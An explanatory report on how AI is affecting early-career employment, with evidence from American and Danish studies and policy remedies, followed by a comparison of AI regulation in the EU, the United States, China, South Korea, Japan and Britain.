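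In the May 2026 version, junior employment at adopting firms started to fall in early 2023 and was about 9% lower than at other firms after six quarters. Senior employment showed no such break. Juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave, but junior hiring fell by much more. Employment fell most for juniors from mid-ranking universities and less for those from the most and least prestigious ones.

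Hosseini and Lichtinger use a version of the task model to explain why firms seem to want fewer inexperienced workers, even though AI usually helps those workers most in experiments. In their model, AI takes over the simplest tasks, which juniors used to do, and lets each junior finish the remaining ones faster. If a firm needs its tasks done in fairly fixed proportions, both changes reduce the number of juniors it needs. Juniors gain only if AI lets them take over work that used to require a senior. The job advertisements show firms dropping tasks exposed to AI from junior roles, but moving very little senior work into them.

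The strongest contrary evidence comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots daily or said they saved over an hour a day.

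Young Danes' employment has also fallen in several exposed occupations, but no faster at workplaces that encourage chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point in the share of early-career workers at those workplaces. Since that share is about 8%, the relative decline is at most about 4%, less than half of what Hosseini and Lichtinger found at American adopters. Even at the upper limit of Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates, chatbot adoption would explain less than a quarter of the overall Danish decline.

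The two studies define adoption very differently. About 43% of the Danish workplaces encouraged chatbots, which may mean little more than telling staff they could use one. An American firm that recruits someone to build AI into its operations is probably planning larger changes. The Danish data also end in December 2024, before AI agents became common, but that can't fully explain the difference in results, because the American decline had already reached 9% by then.

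Both studies raise the possibility that firms cut hiring before AI can do the work because they expect it soon will. A firm that plans to automate a job in two years has good reason not to train someone for it now. If firms without AI are doing this too, comparing them with adopters will understate AI's effect. Hosseini and Lichtinger add that the decline could be temporary if employers have overestimated what AI will be able to do.

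The Danish records do show people's work changing. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with an AI programme had taken on entirely new tasks because of the chatbots, compared with 8% elsewhere. Chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. People who change occupation may be unusually ambitious, so this is weaker evidence than the near-zero averages.

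There is less evidence from other countries. A contributor to a British study, commenting on Iscenko and Curto Millet's *Looking for the Ladder*, says that British firms have hired less for exposed jobs than for other jobs in the same firm. India and the Philippines, where many people write software or answer calls for foreign companies, could be hit harder than any country in these studies.

### The case for blaming interest rates

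Iscenko and Curto Millet, economists at Google, attribute the fall in young people's employment in software and customer service to the Federal Reserve's interest rate rises, which began in March 2022. Job advertisements for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked that spring, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. Almost half of the fall in employment had happened by June 2023. OpenAI didn't release a version of ChatGPT with privacy guarantees for companies until that August, so it seems unlikely that firms across the country had reorganised around a chatbot by June.

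They also show how an ordinary hiring freeze can look as if it were aimed at young workers. If an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year, it ends the year with no 22-year-olds. The group aged 22 to 25 is then a quarter smaller, while the older groups stay the same size because as many people age into each one as age out.

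This is a good reason not to treat the age pattern alone as a sign of AI. It doesn't explain why hiring fell more in exposed occupations, so the argument also relies on interest rates. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates affect overall employment but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. In the August data, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changes the 18-point gap by only a tenth of a point. But the sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work.

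The Census Bureau paper gives interest rates a larger role, estimating that they could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment by mid-2025. *Class of 2026* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank, points to low hiring across the economy as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties.

The timing suggests that both explanations are partly right. Higher interest rates and the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom can explain much of the fall in 2022 and 2023, but they don't explain well why the gap kept widening until June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked and begun to come down. AI explains the later years better, because it was improving quickly and more firms were using it. Remote work may also have contributed, since it makes new staff harder to train.

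### What the data of late 2026 show

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without a degree. One would expect more unemployed graduates if young people were losing access to office jobs. The paper uses the monthly survey behind the official American unemployment rate. It compares June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers because graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year.

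This doesn't contradict the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop still counts as employed. In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the jobs young people lost in exposed ones, so their total employment fell by only about 2%. Their main loss may be in the kind of work they do and what they learn from it.

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, has looked for disruption across the whole labour market. It tracks how the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release and compares this with the early years of computers and the internet, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. After 33 months, the mix was changing only slightly faster than in those periods, and the change had begun before ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026)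 reports that Yale's October 2026 analysis still found no clear effect on employment.

The fall in employment in the payroll data would barely show up in a measure this broad. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in employment among those exposed young workers equals at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample.

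Exposure scores can also mislead, because they rate what AI could do. Brookings found little relation between these scores and what people used Claude for. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures of exposure, including one based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, and got similar results for young workers.

The largest estimate of the gap, published in November, put white-collar employment 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. It comes from a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar jobs have fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million.

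The 700,000 figure is more reliable than the 1.5 million, which assumes that white-collar jobs would have kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. The researchers acknowledge that neither figure isolates the effect of AI. They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed.

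### Programmers, translators and call centres

Software is the main test of whether AI replaces skilled workers or makes them more useful. In the keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan argued that coding agents aren't replacing engineers, because writing code was never most of the job. He added that each wave of programming tools since machine code has made engineers nearly ten times as productive, yet the number of engineers has grown by a factor of roughly 10,000. He and Kapoor also looked at companies that had blamed AI for layoffs and found that all of them were under financial pressure.

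Demand for software has been very elastic. Whenever code got cheaper, people found far more uses for it. Nobody knows whether that will continue, but this history is a good reason to doubt that the number of engineers will fall by 90% if each becomes ten times as productive.

The argument is less convincing for people starting out. Earlier tools helped engineers of every level write code, but *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) notes that language models overlap with the tasks firms usually give to junior developers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found substantial employment declines among young workers in software development and other occupations, and their overall result is about the same when all computer occupations are excluded. Young developers' employment has also fallen in Denmark, although the firms that encourage chatbot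 use don't account for the decline.

Narayanan could be right about engineers as a whole even if firms need fewer juniors. But engineers have traditionally learned to decide what to build, and to take responsibility for the result, by spending years building things. If firms stop hiring juniors, they could run short of experienced engineers in the 2030s, unless AI can do the senior work by then or people find another way to learn it. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, because a junior it trains can leave for a competitor.

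According to Narayanan, machine translation was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, and official forecasters expect this to continue. He suggests there is almost no limit to how much text people could want translated.

Total employment can stay stable even when workers in some occupations are worse off. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes found in *Lost in Translation* (2025) that translator jobs grew more slowly in the parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more. Many translators are freelancers, and if a client starts paying them less to correct a machine's draft instead of translating the text themselves, they earn less but still count as employed.

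One would expect the largest job losses in customer service because demand is inelastic. Customers don't have many more complaints when it gets cheaper to answer them. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, found that an AI assistant helped support staff resolve about 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains for novices. If the number of problems stayed the same, a company could handle them with about 13% fewer people. It might instead answer faster or keep its staff for longer. Customer service is also one of the occupations in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found substantial declines in employment among young workers.

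Companies' use of AI may also threaten jobs more as they move beyond chatbots. Brookings cites 2025 figures from Anthropic showing that about half of the use of its chatbot, Claude, was to help people with their work. But among businesses that had connected Claude to their own software, 77% of use was to automate tasks.

### Helping people who never got the job

The best-studied precedent for slow, concentrated job losses is the surge of Chinese imports into the United States. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared places whose industries faced a lot of Chinese competition with places that faced little. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007 to these imports. The worst-hit places had higher unemployment and lower wages for years, although many economists had expected workers to move to other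 industries or towns. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), the same researchers found that the surge had levelled off by about 2010, yet these places still had lower incomes and employment rates in 2019.

The total number of jobs in these places eventually recovered. *Places versus People* (2025), by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two co-authors, attributes this mainly to people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived and later took jobs outside manufacturing. AI seems to be having the opposite effect, sparing established workers and shutting out newcomers. Young people can change plans more easily than a 50-year-old machinist, but they are also the group that made the last recovery possible.

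In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that male Canadian graduates who left university in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first and took around ten years to catch up. They did so largely by moving to better employers once the economy improved. Graduates would find this harder if AI had permanently removed the junior jobs in their field.

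Retraining is the most popular remedy, and its record is mixed. Benjamin Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for people who lost their jobs to imports. Some officials who decided applications were stricter than others, so similar workers got different decisions by luck. Those who got in earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years than those who were turned down, but by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year.

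Programmes that train people for specific jobs local employers need to fill have done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of such programmes in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found large, lasting gains in earnings. Most participants were low-paid workers, and the programmes screened applicants first. This approach also requires knowing which jobs will still need people when the course ends, which is difficult when AI can learn much of a junior programmer's work faster than a student can finish a degree.

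Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one part of the difference, and it doesn't require anyone to predict which skills will last. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered this to workers aged 50 and over, covering half the difference for up to two years, subject to a cap. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above the age threshold with workers just below it. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The researchers concluded that the programme paid for itself.

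None of this helps a graduate who was never hired. Wage insurance requires an old wage to compare with the new one. Trade Adjustment Assistance required an official finding that imports had caused a particular group of workers to lose their jobs. American unemployment insurance is for people with recent earnings who lost a job through no fault of their own. Even a generous fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI would miss most of the losses described above if applicants had to show a letter of dismissal.

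Official statistics miss these losses for similar reasons. Layoffs are recorded, and employers may have to notify the government before large ones, but they don't report jobs they decided not to advertise. The unemployment rate generally counts only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks, so it leaves out graduates who have given up for now or gone back to university. Fairlie and Wu therefore also counted people who say they want a job but aren't searching. This raised recent graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, though the broader rate showed no significant increase in 2026. To catch the problem early, a government would have to track hiring by age and occupation every month, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues now do with private payroll data.

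Some benefit systems already cover people looking for their first job. Danes who finish a vocational or university course can claim unemployment benefit without having worked, if they join an insurance fund soon after they qualify. This supports them while they search, but it doesn't give them experience. A subsidy for firms that hire and train people in their first job would address the lack of experience more directly. It would also make up for some of the training that firms neglect because their competitors may gain from it. Some of the money would go to firms that would have hired the same people anyway, so a government would do well to start with a trial and limit it to occupations where junior hiring has fallen.

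Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, wants governments to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs, Irwin and Brown report. He wants them to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. When employers compete for staff, workers have more choice and can ask for better pay.

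Neither the hiring subsidy nor Sperling's plan requires anyone to prove that AI caused a particular loss, so both would help young people even if interest rates were the main cause. If employers have stopped hiring because they expect too much of AI, a temporary subsidy could keep junior jobs open until those expectations change. If AI really can do the work, care and teaching jobs would still give people an income, but they wouldn't train the next generation of engineers or accountants.

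## How and why do AI rules differ between jurisdictions?

AI rules differ most in when the government intervenes. China checks an AI service before the public can use it. The EU sets duties in advance and fines companies that break them. California requires the largest developers to publish how they manage the worst risks, while Japan mostly asks companies to cooperate. The US federal government has no general AI law, but an order it issued in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for almost three weeks.

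Regulatory divergence means that jurisdictions' AI rules increasingly differ in what they require, whom they cover, and when they apply. Steady AI progress gives governments time to write rules, but they may still write different ones.

### The EU's law and its moving dates

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI by risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and treats others as "high-risk", such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Makers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and check that the system complies with the law before they sell it.

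Developers of general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, have separate duties. They must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must also test such a model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

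The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Most high-risk rules were also due to start in August 2026, but companies had no technical standards to follow. The Commission asked two European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the law, so the delay left companies to work out for themselves what the law required.

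The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, therefore postponed the deadlines. Duties for listed uses such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. That was six days before the first of the old deadlines. METR found in November that AI's time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If that pace continues, the time horizon will grow about 22-fold during a 16-month delay.

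The Omnibus also changed the rules themselves, mostly to make them lighter. An AI component that only improves convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, and companies must help their staff understand AI but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. But from 2 December 2026, the EU also bans AI that makes realistic intimate images of people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. These two bans cover apps built for the purpose, and also general image generators if users can reliably get such images from them and the developer hasn't taken reasonable precautions.

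Under one clarification, a company that has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline can generally keep selling the same design to private customers without meeting the high-risk rules. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. Makers of equipment that stays the same for years could therefore benefit for a long time, while a company that updates its AI every few months might lose the exemption almost at once, or put off a useful update to keep it.

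### Washington's unwritten rules

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June. It directs the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The legal forum Just Security points out that the order couldn't have created a licence anyway, because it cites no statute that would allow one.

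Ten days later the US government used its existing export control powers to restrict Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls required the company to cut off foreign nationals, wherever they were. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

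In the same month, OpenAI initially limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI objected to this process becoming "the long-term default".

Two think tanks that usually disagree about regulation described the result as licensing in practice. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the argument in June, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made it after the administration had reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August without publishing it. They have a good argument, because a developer that turns down a voluntary review now knows that the government can stop its product by other means. But two cases in one month don't amount to a settled system, and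 nobody outside the government can tell when it will act. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still didn't know which models the framework covers, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### American states and the fight to override them

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to report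 critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, but if lives are in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act is similar because its governor and legislators agreed to bring it close to California's text. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and applies from January 2027.

Colorado instead targeted discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Its 2024 law would have required companies to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their systems. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people when AI has been used, explain decisions that go against them, and give them a chance of human review. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the federal Justice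 Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's discrimination law.

The federal government has tried several times to override state laws like these. A budget bill would have banned states from enforcing them for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes a second Republican attempt that November. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court.

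By 2026, proposals in Congress to limit state AI laws also included federal rules. A draft by a House Republican and a House Democrat would set up a federal framework and suspend certain state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. Congress has yet to pass either.

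### China, South Korea, Japan and Britain

China regulates AI services mainly through the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also controls online content. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China has had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, as almost any chatbot could, the company must also complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. Research and internal business use are exempt.

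Technical guidance that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 shows what the assessment involves, although a national standard has since replaced the guidance. A company had to write at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. The company also had to write at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system and history. The model could refuse no more than 5% of these, so a company couldn't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

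Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content, some visible to users and others stored as hidden data in the file.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It resembles the EU's law in outline, with extra duties for "high-impact" uses such as medicine and hiring and for models trained with at least 10^26 operations. But the largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

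Japan's 2025 AI law imposes no fines. It calls on companies to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate problems and give advice. Britain has no general AI law. Its existing regulators apply their own rules to AI in their sectors, and the government's AI Security Institute tests leading models by agreement with their developers.

| Jurisdiction | Who must comply | What triggers a duty | What they owe | Maximum penalty | Dates |
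|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: banned uses | Anyone selling or using AI in the EU | A use on the list | Avoid it | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | February 2025, two more bans from December 2026 |
| EU: general-purpose models | Developers offering models in the EU | Release, with more duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation and training summary, then risk tests and incident reports | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
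| EU: high-risk uses | Makers and business users | A listed use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Risk management, records, human oversight | €15 million or 3% of turnover | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US federal order | Developers who volunteer | NSA finds strong hacking ability | Early access for the government | None in the order | June 2026 |
| California | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million | Training above 10^26 operations | Published safety plan, model reports, incident reports | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
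| New York | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar, with incident reports in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | January 2027 |
| Colorado | Makers and users of decision software | AI that influences decisions such as hiring or lending | Notices, explanations, human review | $20,000 per violation | January 2027 |
| China | Providers of public services | Launch, and any AI-generated content | Security assessment, filing, labels | Suspension, plus fines under other laws | August 2023, labels from September 2025 |
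| South Korea | Companies serving Korean users | Generative or high-impact AI, or 10^26 operations | Notices, labels, risk management | About $20,000 | January 2026, fines later |
| Japan | AI businesses | No specific trigger | Cooperation with government policy | None | 2025 |
| UK | Companies under existing regulators | Existing law | Varies by sector | Varies by sector | No general AI law |

### One model in four places

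Suppose a San Francisco company with annual revenue of $10 billion has just trained a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. It wants to release the same chatbot, which writes text and makes images, in the EU, California, China and Japan in December 2026.

- In the EU, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the 10^25 threshold, and appoint a representative in the EU. It must carry out the tests and publish the training summary described above, and tell users that they are talking to an AI. Its output needs a machine-readable mark from the first day, because, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains, only systems already on sale before 2 August got extra time. It also needs safeguards against intimate images made without consent. It doesn't need permission to launch.
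- In California, it must publish its safety plan and a report on the new model, set up a way for staff to raise concerns anonymously, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Other state laws require a summary of the training data and, if the chatbot has over a million monthly users, hidden marks in images and a free tool to detect them. California doesn't require permission either.
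- In China, it would probably need a local partner, since the country limits foreign ownership of online services. The partner would have to complete the security assessment and wait for the authorities to accept the filing. The company would have to retrain or filter the model to give acceptable answers about politics, and add both kinds of label.
- In Japan, it has no new form to file. Privacy, copyright and consumer law still apply, and the government would expect it to follow voluntary guidelines for AI businesses.

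The federal government would probably also want to see the model before any of these launches, if it is good at hacking.

Most of the safety work for the EU and California overlaps, so the company can test the model once and use the results in both sets of documents. It could also show the same results to Japanese officials. But it can't really release the same model in China, and the leading American developers don't offer their chatbots in mainland China.

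Even the similar laws differ in their details. Suppose thieves copy the model but nobody gets hurt. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, the company would report the theft as a serious security breach within five days. California requires a report on stolen models only if the theft leads to death or injury. The penalties also differ, since the EU could fine this company up to $300 million for breaking its rules on general-purpose models, 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

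### Why the rules drift apart

Governments tend to regulate AI with the tools they already have. The EU passed its AI Act mainly under the treaty article on the internal market, which it also uses for rules on toys and machinery. The Act therefore has standards and checks before sale, like other product laws. American law leaves more to lawsuits after something goes wrong. Chinese officials already required websites and publishers to get approval, and they extended that requirement to chatbots. Japanese ministries often rely on guidance that companies follow without the threat of fines. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, described a similar split in *Digital Empires* (2023), with an American model built around markets, a Chinese one around the state and a European one around rights.

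Legal tradition explains the form of AI rules better than their strictness, which depends more on industrial interests. Europe has few developers of the largest models, so its rules for those models fall mostly on American companies, while its high-risk rules also fall on European banks and manufacturers. The EU postponed the high-risk rules but not the rules for the largest models. It also moved machinery out of the main high-risk rules and into the law that already governs machines.

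The EU gives an alternative explanation for the delay, which is that the standards are missing. This can't fully explain it, because general-purpose models have no official standards either. The European Parliament notes that the Commission hasn't asked for any and points developers to the code of practice instead. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that officials presented the Omnibus as a way to protect Europe's competitiveness, but that its changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly give Brussels more time.

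In the United States, industrial and security interests conflict. RANE warns that restricting American models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors sell theirs abroad. The administration took office promising to leave AI companies alone, yet Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" in which the administration intervenes in individual companies without clear rules.

Security rules are particularly hard to align. Regulators in Brussels could copy California's law, which is public, but not the NSA's threshold, which is classified. If the federal framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, a company might have to choose between following that framework and meeting a foreign regulator's demands.

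Rules can also diverge without anyone deciding that they should, because legislatures amend them one at a time, for local reasons. In 2024, Colorado's rules for hiring software were due to start in February 2026 and the EU's in August 2026, and both required risk management. Companies and Colorado's governor then opposed the state's law, while the EU didn't finish writing its standards in time. Colorado's rules now start in January 2027 without the risk-management programme, and the EU's start in December 2027 with it.

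### The Brussels effect

In 2012 Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules for the world without asking anyone else to agree. Companies may follow the EU's rules everywhere because that is simpler than running two versions of a product. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights under the EU's data protection law to its customers worldwide. Governments may also copy the EU's law, sometimes at the urging of companies that already comply.

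The effect depends on five conditions, and AI meets them unevenly.

The first is a large market, which the EU has, with about 450 million fairly rich consumers. The second is the capacity to enforce the rules. The Commission has formal powers, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents. But Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complain that the most demanding duties rely on what developers report about themselves, and call for the EU to build the capacity to check those reports.

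Third, the EU's rules have to be the strictest, because a company that meets the strictest rules usually meets the others too. The EU's published duties for the largest models are the strictest, but China is stricter about content, and in June 2026 the United States was stricter about who could use a model. Fourth, companies must not be able to avoid the rules by moving. The AI Act meets this condition well because it applies to anyone who puts AI on the EU market, wherever they are based.

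Finally, running separate versions has to be hard or expensive. AI meets this condition only in part. Training a second model for Europe would be very expensive, so a rule about how developers train or test a model is likely to affect users everywhere. The service built on the model is much easier to split, because a company can show a notice, block a feature or filter an answer according to the user's country. The EU is therefore likely to have more influence over safety testing than over what users see.

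Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to AI in 2022 and thought large American technology companies were especially likely to follow EU rules abroad when selling high-risk systems. The EU has postponed its rules for those systems, so nobody can test the prediction yet.

The clearest case in 2026 of a single government changing a leading AI product worldwide was the US export controls of June. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not separate them from its American users, so it applied the strictest reading to everyone, as Bradford's theory would predict. Governments outside the EU can also have this effect, and a government has even more power over developers based in its own country.

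### Standards and company habits

Technical standards could bring the rules closer without a treaty. Two countries with different laws can accept the same test report if both laws refer to the same standard. California's law requires large developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account. It also lets the state accept a suitable federal rule in place of its own incident-reporting requirement.

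So far the standards have come too slowly to do much of this. An international standard for managing AI in organisations has existed since 2023, but the European bodies wrote a separate one because the AI Act is about product safety and people's rights, not how well a company meets its own goals. The EU, China, South Korea and California also all have rules for marking AI-generated content, and California moved the start of its rule to 2 August 2026 to match the EU's date. But China specifies its own format for the hidden data in these marks, so a picture made for China and elsewhere may need two.

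Company practice has done more to align the rules. Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that tied stronger precautions to more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon had their own versions. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such plans. The EU asked for one in its code of practice in July 2025, California required one that September, and New York followed in December. Agreement was easier because governments were adopting a practice that companies had started, but this also means the laws require much that leading developers were already doing.

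### What the record of 2025 and 2026 favours

On balance, AI rules seem likely to diverge, except those for the largest models. The EU, California and New York all now want developers of those models to assess extreme risks, publish or document a safety plan and report incidents, and South Korea has related duties. Washington and Brussels also sought the same thing at about the same time. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed a deal with Anthropic for access to its Mythos model one day before Trump signed the June order. The order closely resembles a Biden-era requirement that Trump had revoked, though the earlier version was mandatory.

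Elsewhere the gaps have widened. The EU has delayed its most distinctive rules, Colorado has dropped the American law that most resembled them, and Japan chose a law without penalties after seeing the EU's. Canada's comprehensive AI bill lapsed in Parliament in January 2025. Other governments still borrow from the EU, and South Korea and Vietnam did pass laws that sort AI by risk. But South Korea's fines are tiny, so its law lacks the force of the EU's.

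AI rules appear to be converging partly because the EU is moving towards other jurisdictions. Until December 2027, a company that sells hiring software in the EU will have few duties specific to AI, much like its competitors in Japan. If the EU keeps to its new dates, the difference will then grow again.

A global agreement would change this, but none is close. Uuk reports that the EU renewed its push for one after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said working with Congress would take time.

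### Costs, and who pays them

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra costs for certain high-risk systems. At the upper end, the extra cost of one system would be about 2% of annual sales for a business with a turnover of €2 million and about 0.002% for one with a turnover of €2 billion. Estimates in this range go back to a 2021 study for the Commission, which predates ChatGPT and the final text of the law, so the real cost could be quite different.

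This is the cost of one strict law, though, not of several different ones. Divergence adds costs because companies do similar work twice and face uncertainty. After the June export controls, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A developer could spend a lot on such a system and never need it. There is no good estimate of these costs for AI as a whole. They probably matter little to the developers of the largest models, which spend billions on training, and much more to a small firm that wants to sell one medical product in five countries.

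There is little evidence that companies move to escape AI rules. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to. A company can't avoid the Act by moving its head office, because the Act applies to AI products offered in the EU wherever the company is based.

Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU in 2024, and Apple launched its AI features there months later than in the United States. Meta blamed uncertainty over European regulation, where the main dispute was over data protection, and Apple blamed a law on competition in digital markets. Both companies also had an interest in making those laws look harmful. These cases are evidence that European digital rules as a whole delay some products, but they are weaker evidence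 that the AI Act does.

The EU's data protection law gives more concrete evidence of the effects of strict rules. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues found in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users, and better privacy may justify losing some apps. Still, the finding is a reason to expect small developers to be the first to leave a market with strict rules.

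In the largest interruption of 2026, which was unrelated to Europe, nobody could use Fable 5 for 19 days, including Americans whom the order didn't target. An opinion piece from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that federal checks before release could give Washington the kind of veto Beijing already has over which AI its citizens use. The comparison goes too far on present evidence, since the June order is about hacking and China's rules cover political speech. But because the framework is unpublished, it is hard to show that officials are using their leverage only for security.

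### Gaps between the laws

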